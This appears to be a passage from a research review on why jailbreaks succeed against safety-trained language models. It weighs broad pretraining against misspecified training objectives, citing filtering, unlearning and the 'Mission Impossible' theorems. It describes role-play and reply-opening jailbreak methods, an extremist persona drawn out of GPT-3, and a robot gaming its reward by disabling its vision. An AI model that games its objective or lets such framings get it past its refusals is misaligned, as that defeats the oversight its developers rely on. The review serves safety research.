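| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up about 1% of the training text. Some closely matched the situations in the first column, so a model could have learned those answers almost directly. The second column is better evidence because the researchers wrote no documents for those questions. The good examples still had a large effect there. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing text about AI.

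The difference partly survived post-training. With a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. This resembles the result with toxic data, where bad examples made the model worse before correction but better after it. If that pattern is general, training on bad text may be useful to a company that controls its finished model, but risky for an open-weight model, since anyone can undo the correction.

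None of this shows that a developer can remove villains from a model. Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, but they left in human murderers and swindlers. They measured how the model behaves as an AI assistant, but not whether a user could talk it into playing someone else. Good examples probably make the good assistant more likely at the start of a conversation, but in the mixture model of Wolf and colleagues, making the villain rarer at the start only slightly lengthens the prompt needed to bring it out.

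### Dual-use science, rediscovery and recognising harm

Much dangerous knowledge is also useful science, so a filter that catches nearly all of it will also catch a lot of harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology filter from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict weapons filter mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology. Better classifiers would reduce these mistakes, but when a vaccine researcher and an attacker need the same fact, no classifier can remove it for only the attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

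A capable model might also work out what the developer left out. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three models unlearn 20 famous algorithms, one at a time, then gave them problems that required the missing algorithm. The models could run code and try again after a failure. Without hints, Gemma 4 12B recovered Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm in 88.3% of attempts, but there were 9 of the 20 that no model recovered. With step-by-step hints, Gemma recovered all 20 at least once.

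Some of those successes may have come from knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. But the models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so their failures are weak evidence of what the best models of 2026 could rediscover. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which researchers also remove the results that lead to a theorem or algorithm, then use a proof checker or hidden tests to judge whether the model has rediscovered it.

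Algorithms are unusually easy to rediscover because a model can check its work by running a program. But if only an experiment would show which mutation makes a particular virus spread, a model can't work it out by reasoning alone. Filtering should therefore keep measured facts out of a model's reach for longer than methods and plans, though a model with a search tool could look the facts up. O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has since warned on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and that even aggressive filtering won't hold up as models improve.

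A model without dangerous knowledge may also fail to recognise a dangerous request. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

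The researchers suggest that the successful model was only separating familiar text from unfamiliar text. Filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were missing from their training. Recognizing unfamiliar text may be enough for a model that should refuse a whole subject, but not for one that has to help with vaccines and refuse to help with weapons, or for one that screens other people's requests. Developers who filter may therefore still need an unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues, for example, got the harmful documents for testing their filters from a helpful-only version of Claude.

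## Is the cause broad pretraining or a misspecified objective?

Filtering pretraining data can leave a model with little dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover, which suggests that broad pretraining is the cause. But developers also choose what to reward, and a model with the same knowledge and a better training objective might refuse much more reliably. The answer affects whether a developer would change the data or the objective.

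### Three ways a system can go wrong

A misspecified objective is a training goal that a system can fully meet without doing what its designers wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess. The robot could get a perfect score by disabling its own vision, so more training would not help. Harm from a wrong objective remains "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so a useful test for a misspecified objective is whether the harm would persist under those conditions.

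A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, but every door in its training mazes is red. In a maze with blue doors, the agent may head for some other red object. Training it with doors of many colours would probably solve the problem.

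Breadth of learned ability is a separate issue from a misspecified objective. Suppose the cleaning robot learned its skills from videos of everything people do in offices, including a few of burglars opening safes. The robot might have the right objective and clean any office well, but it could also open a safe for someone who found the right way to ask.

Amodei and colleagues did not list broad pretraining as a cause of accidents. The nearest item on their list is "poorly curated training data". They also described cases in which designers can judge any single action correctly but lack the resources to judge enough of them. Safety training has this difficulty because people can tell whether one answer is harmful but can't check a model's answers to every possible role-play scenario.

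Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, use "misspecification" more broadly, to mean any gap between what designers intended and what they built. They include the web text used to train GPT-3, which they count as misspecified data, and failures in situations unlike those in training. By that definition, broad pretraining is a kind of misspecification, so the question is open only under the narrower definition.

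### What alignment researchers expected

Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to do what people want. In 2016, researchers in the field were already discussing "prosaic" AI, meaning very capable AI built with existing methods and no new theory of intelligence. This was a good guess about what companies would build. But in that discussion, reinforcement learning was the likely training method, and the main worry was that developers could make a system pursue an easily measured reward but not human wishes. For example, an automated company might maximise its profit and end up manipulating people and influencing governments. The discussion did not focus on models that learn from much of the internet and would explain its contents to anyone.

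Amodei and colleagues also wrote mainly about systems that act in the world. They thought systems that only make recommendations had relatively little potential for harm, and they left deliberate misuse to other researchers. They mentioned that a language model might write offensive text while treating it as acceptable, but only as an example of a system failing outside its training conditions.

Hubinger and colleagues divided alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means making the training goal match what the designers intend. Inner alignment means making sure that any goal the model learns to pursue matches the training goal. They warned that in unfamiliar situations a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". This is close to mismatched generalisation, in which a model can interpret a disguised request but its safety training does not carry over. However,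 their warning was about models that search for ways to achieve an internal goal, which a jailbroken chatbot may not have.

By 2021, researchers were applying these ideas to language models. Kenton and colleagues challenged the assumption that a system that only writes text could do little serious harm. They foresaw that such systems might spread information on how to make weapons, and they blamed web data for the offensive output of existing models. But they focused on harm from designers' mistakes and excluded malicious use. A jailbreak involves both a design flaw and a user who exploits it, so it fits only partly within the paper's scope.

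Working at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They expected helpfulness and harmlessness to conflict when a user asks for help with something harmful. They said the assistant should politely refuse such requests and, ideally, recognise them when they are disguised.

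In one experiment, Askell and colleagues gave models a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with a good assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but models given this prompt often avoided harmful behaviour, so the assistant's personality was enough to produce some caution. Askell and colleagues planned to test their assistants against determined attackers only after they had a reliable starting point.

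Their pretraining text was 32% books, with film scripts among the smaller sources, so it included plenty of villains. In April 2022, about seven months before ChatGPT's release, the follow-up *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raised the concern that training with human feedback might align models only "on the surface", and that harmful tendencies might remain and appear "in more subtle contexts".

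### Early warnings about web text

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had five language models continue each one 25 times. They scored the continuations with an automatic tool for detecting rude or abusive comments. Even when the opening was harmless, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic was between 44% and 60%, depending on the model. They also found a significant amount of offensive and unreliable material in the web text used to train GPT-2, and called for more careful selection of pretraining data. Researchers still test models on these openings. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), for example, uses about 1,200 of the hardest ones.

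That work dealt with offensive language. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) also examined what GPT-3 knew and the characters it could play. The model, which had not been trained to refuse requests, could answer detailed questions about extremist groups, and at first its answers were fairly neutral. When asked whether the anonymous author behind the QAnon conspiracy theory was a military intelligence official, it answered that there was no evidence. When the prompt included three example answers written from a believer's point of view, it answered that he was.

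Those three examples changed only who seemed to be answering and did not teach GPT-3 the conspiracy theory. McGuffie and Newhouse had needed 10 to 12 hours of further training to get a comparable effect from GPT-2. Their evidence is sample outputs rather than measured success rates, but it shows a model combining niche knowledge with an extremist persona more than two years before DAN. They judged OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried more about unregulated copies, much as people now worry about open-weight models.

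According to Kenton and colleagues, Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that developers could not curate such large datasets and that this could harm society. The same year, Bommasani and colleagues surveyed the opportunities and risks of large general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues cite that survey on the misuse of models for crime and misinformation.

The alignment agendas of 2016 and 2019 concentrated on other dangers, but the parts of this problem were known before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers had described toxic web text, dangerous knowledge, extremist personas, disguised requests and the possibility of shallow training. Their work doesn't describe the combination, in which a company trains a model to refuse, the model keeps almost everything it would need to comply, and ordinary users get past the refusals by putting the request in a story.

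### The argument for breadth

The case for blaming breadth can be set out in four steps:

1. Developers chose text prediction as the goal of pretraining, and their models achieved it as intended.
2. The text contained dangerous knowledge and many villains, so a model had to learn about both to predict it well.
3. Safety training covered a much narrower range of situations.
4. Jailbreaks work in the gap between what pretraining covered and what safety training covered.

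If this is right, we can explain why jailbreaks work without assuming a misspecified objective. Each training stage worked as intended, but pretraining was much broader than safety fine-tuning.

The first step is questionable because predicting all text may be the wrong goal for an assistant, even if it is exactly what the developers asked for. With perfect learning and unlimited data, a text predictor would continue a poisoner's notebook with a recipe that works. Getting better at the task makes the result more dangerous, as happens when an objective is misspecified.

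A defender of the argument could reply that pretraining is only the first stage, and that developers never meant the base model to be the finished assistant. The same objective would also be harmless if the corpus contained only cookery books. Both points are true, but the second makes the two explanations harder to separate. During pretraining, a model is trained only to match the corpus, so a developer who chooses a different corpus also changes what the model is trained to do. At this stage, "the data was too broad" and "the objective was wrong" can describe the same decision.

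The distinction is clearer in post-training, where developers choose the rewards separately from the text that gave the model its knowledge.

### Narrow systems can fail too

Web text contains dangerous knowledge and villains, but it is less clear that this is why safety training fails. Image classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to pictures, can be easy to fool even when their training is very narrow. A classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs has no villains to imitate, yet an attacker can make it give the wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

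Deciding whether to refuse is also a kind of classification, so it might be just as fragile in a narrowly pretrained model. If a model were trained only on recipes and then taught to refuse any that contain nuts, some odd way of asking would probably still produce a recipe for walnut cake. Researchers have jailbroken models that they had taught to refuse school mathematics, so refusals can fail even when the forbidden content is harmless. But those models had broad pretraining, so testing this idea would require a model with narrow pretraining.

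Wei and colleagues point out that fooling a classifier causes an error, while a jailbreak brings out an ability the model has. An attacker gets a wrong label from the cat classifier but a cake recipe from the recipe model, and may get help with a weapon from a model with broad knowledge. So broad knowledge may not be necessary for a refusal to fail, but it determines how much harm the failure can do.

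Breadth also gives attackers more methods to try. An image classifier accepts only pictures, whereas a language model can read many languages and codes and play many characters, and safety training has to work for all of them. In 2023, Wei and colleagues expected the number of possible attacks to grow rapidly as models gained abilities. They may be right, but newer models are not always easier to break. Two models far more capable than GPT-4 withstood all 1,500 combinations in FAR.AI's tests in 2026. Their developers had invested heavily in defences, which suggests that a developer can offset some of the effect of breadth without making the model less broad.

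### Helpfulness as a choice

The gap between pretraining and safety training is partly a result of what developers reward. They train a model to help with almost any request and then to refuse certain kinds. A company could instead build an assistant that answers only approved kinds of requests, such as questions about its own products. This assistant would not be rewarded for answering a dangerous question in a story, because neither dangerous questions nor stories would be approved, but most people would find it much less useful. Rewarding general helpfulness is therefore a specification choice, with the known drawback that role-play can draw out dangerous answers.

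This looks more like poor generalisation of a good objective than a misspecified one. Askell and colleagues defined helpfulness as a clear attempt to do what the user asks, as long as this isn't harmful. A model that fully met this standard would write the thriller and leave out the working recipe. The difficulty comes from turning the standard into a reward, because people can rate only a limited number of conversations. If they could rate all of them, the exception for harmful tasks would apply in stories too.

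The objective usually also includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which leaves every harmful answer with some probability. In the invented example given earlier, the reward's poor coverage of stories did far more damage than this penalty, raising the chance of a harmful answer from 0.67% to 88%. But even at 0.67%, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, so both the reward's coverage and the penalty would need fixing.

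### Jailbreaks on requests the training covered

Wei and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that all jailbreaks exploit the gap between what pretraining covers and what safety training covers. They trace competing objectives to "the optimization objective rather than the dataset or model size". The models' safety training had drawn on examples like their 32 test requests. Even so, GPT-4 answered some of those requests, written in ordinary English, when the prompt also told it how to begin its reply.

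Some researchers argue that even a perfect version of the usual training would leave weaknesses that attackers could exploit. If so, the training objective, which rewards aims that can conflict, is misspecified.

Safety training may well have covered the requests but not their combination with an instruction about how the response should open, but the same could be said of every successful jailbreak. If the only evidence that a prompt falls outside the coverage of safety training is that it worked, no result could count against the argument. Researchers could avoid this by measuring how far each prompt is from the safety data before they test it. If broad pretraining is the cause, attacks should work more often as that distance grows, and prompts very close to the safety data should rarely work.

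Wei and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to mismatched generalisation as well as to competing objectives. Mismatched generalisation occurs because safety fine-tuning is narrower than pretraining, so it doesn't cover everything the model has learned to do. They also suggest that developers may have to build human values into pretraining to remove the conflict between objectives, which would mean changing pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Role-play jailbreaks can exploit both weaknesses, so a successful one is weak evidence for either explanation alone.

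### A theorem that helps both sides

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, tried to prove that jailbreaks are unavoidable under the usual training. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to make a bomb, and a query, the way of asking about it. An attacker can change the query but not the concept. Moving a request into an imaginary world changes the query, so the framework covers role-play.

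Their first theorem concerns pretraining. Let α be the share of prompts behind the corpus that involve harmful concepts. The "mismatch" is the distance between the model's answers and those the real world would give, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. With high probability:

average mismatch on harmful prompts ≤ (mismatch on the training data + ϱ) / α

The term ϱ accounts for the training data being only a sample, and it shrinks as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the two terms in brackets add up to 0.002. If 2% of prompts are harmful, the mismatch on them is at most 0.1, so the model must imitate harmful text quite closely. If only 0.1% are harmful, the limit is 2, which is uninformative because a mismatch can't exceed 1.

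The theorem is good support for the breadth argument, because a model that succeeds at pretraining will reproduce harmful material if the corpus contains enough of it. This guarantee disappears as the harmful share of the corpus approaches zero, but that alone doesn't prove that a model trained on a filtered corpus is safe. The theorem also supports the argument that the objective is misspecified, because the harm follows from success at the training goal.

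#### Why the second theorem is weaker than its name

The second theorem, which Su and colleagues call "Jailbreak is unavoidable", concerns a model after safety training. They count a model as jailbroken on a concept when the total probability of harmful answers reaches a small threshold, *p*. At a *p* of 1%, an attacker would need about 100 tries on average to get one harmful answer. They assume that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible, and that by rewording the query an attacker can shift the model's probabilities by up to a fixed distance towards the harmful ones. Then:

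chance that a jailbreak exists ≥ 1 − γ × (1 − Φ(*a*))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. 1 − Φ(*a*) stands for the region that is both safe and out of the attacker's reach, as a share of all the ways a model could spread probability over its answers. It shrinks as the attacker gets stronger and as the ratio of harmful to safe answers grows. γ measures how tightly training concentrates models in that region, where 1 means no more than chance.

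If the safe region makes up 1% of the possibilities and γ is 10, a jailbreak exists at least 90% of the time. If γ is 100, this lower limit falls to zero. Su and colleagues argue that the safe region is small because there are more ways to write a harmful answer than people can match with safe examples. That is plausible, but safety training is meant to concentrate a model in the safe region. Training that fully succeeded would make γ large enough to bring the limit to zero or below, however small the region was. The theorem therefore shows how much safety training has to achieve, but it doesn't prove that training must fall short.

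In slides about the work, Su and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, as applying to "current RLHF-based safety alignment" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Like Wolf and colleagues' theorem about good and bad components, the result relies on the assumption that harmful behaviour remains possible after training. Su and colleagues had some evidence for this, since other researchers had drawn harmful answers from safety-trained models just by changing how they sampled the text.

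#### The changed objective

Su and colleagues blame the penalty for keeping harmful answers possible. The penalty pulls the new model towards the reference model's response to the same harmful prompt, and the reference model may well comply. They therefore gave the reference model a different prompt. When a training prompt was harmful, they put a sentence in front of it asking for an ethical response, and pulled the new model towards the answers the reference model gave to that version:

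penalty = β × KL(new model on the original prompt ‖ reference model on the safer prompt)

They changed nothing for harmless prompts. They tested the idea with direct preference optimization on a public model. The 11 kinds of test ranged from plain requests to automated attacks and human-written jailbreaks. The table gives attack success rates on two standard sets of harmful requests.

| Test | Before preference training | Standard objective | Changed objective |
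|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, average | 44.5% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 32.3% | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks written by people | 35.5% | 37.2% | 31.1% |
| AdvBench, average | 40.1% | 28.4% | 20.9% |

On HarmBench, standard preference training lowered the average attack success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, while the changed objective lowered it by 7.5. Standard training even made the model slightly more vulnerable to jailbreaks written by people. So the objective matters, and changing it reduced helpfulness only slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6 on a standard test.

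But most of the successful attacks still worked. Su and colleagues report improvement on every task, although the success rate of one kind of attack on AdvBench stayed at 4.0%. The new objective also can't make harmful answers impossible, because the reference model still gives them some probability after the safer prompt. The comparison also changed more than the objective, because GPT-3.5 labeled which training prompts were harmful, and the standard method did not use that information. The labels mattered, since putting the extra sentence in front of harmless prompts too made the model less safe.

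### Changing only the data or only the objective

The two explanations lead to different expectations when a developer changes one thing at a time.

| Change | If breadth is the cause | If the objective is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Remove dangerous text and keep the objective | Jailbroken answers lose their dangerous content | Refusals fail about as often as before |
| Keep the text and improve the objective | New prompts or further training still bring the knowledge out | Most jailbreaks stop working |
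| Keep both and widen the safety training | Jailbreaks fail wherever the new training reaches | Prompts that set one goal against another still work |

Gehman and colleagues ran an early experiment of the first kind. They kept the next-token objective and trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents, chosen to be either non-toxic or toxic. The figures are the chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts.

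| Version of GPT-2 | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Trained further on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Trained further on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

The last two rows differ only in their training text, so the data clearly had a large effect. The toxicity that remained after training on clean text doesn't show that the objective was also to blame, because GPT-2 had already learned from its original corpus. The scores come from an automatic tool that tends to overrate the toxicity of text mentioning minorities, and they measure rude language rather than dangerous knowledge.

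Gehman and colleagues describe testing CTRL, a model that uses control tokens for different kinds of text, with its token set to Wikipedia. It produced toxic text after 44% of harmless openings, almost as often as the other models. This seems to count against the data explanation because they also call the model "trained on just Wikipedia", but the same model produced ordinary web text when they changed the token. The result therefore shows that requesting encyclopaedic writing is poor protection against toxic output, not that a model would learn toxicity from Wikipedia alone.

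The *Deep Ignorance* models are better evidence about dangerous knowledge. Trained on a filtered corpus, they scored at about chance on the stricter biology test, as the breadth explanation predicts. But nobody had trained them to refuse, so the experiment can't show whether filtering would have made refusals harder to break.

The changed objective from Su and colleagues is the closest example here of the second kind of experiment. Jailbreaks became less effective but still worked, so the result doesn't fit either prediction perfectly. A supporter of the objective explanation can fairly argue that the change was small. Pretraining with human preferences would be a bigger change, but it also leaves the harmful material in the model.

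Claude v1.3 resisted role-play attacks in tests by Wei and colleagues, which is some evidence that the breadth of safety training matters. Its failures against combined attacks are harder to interpret because those attacks used both an unfamiliar form and competing instructions.

None of these experiments varied both the corpus and the post-training objective. Four models would be enough for a first attempt. Two would be pretrained with dangerous biology in the corpus and two without, and one of each pair would then be trained on the standard objective and the other on an improved one. Researchers would use the same role-play jailbreaks on all four and record separately how often each model complied and how often its answers were correct. If the corpus mainly affected correctness and the objective mainly affected compliance, broad pretraining would explain why the answers are dangerous, and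 the misspecified objective would explain why the model gives them. If the models without dangerous biology also refused much more reliably on other subjects than the models with it, broad pretraining would have to explain the weak refusals too.
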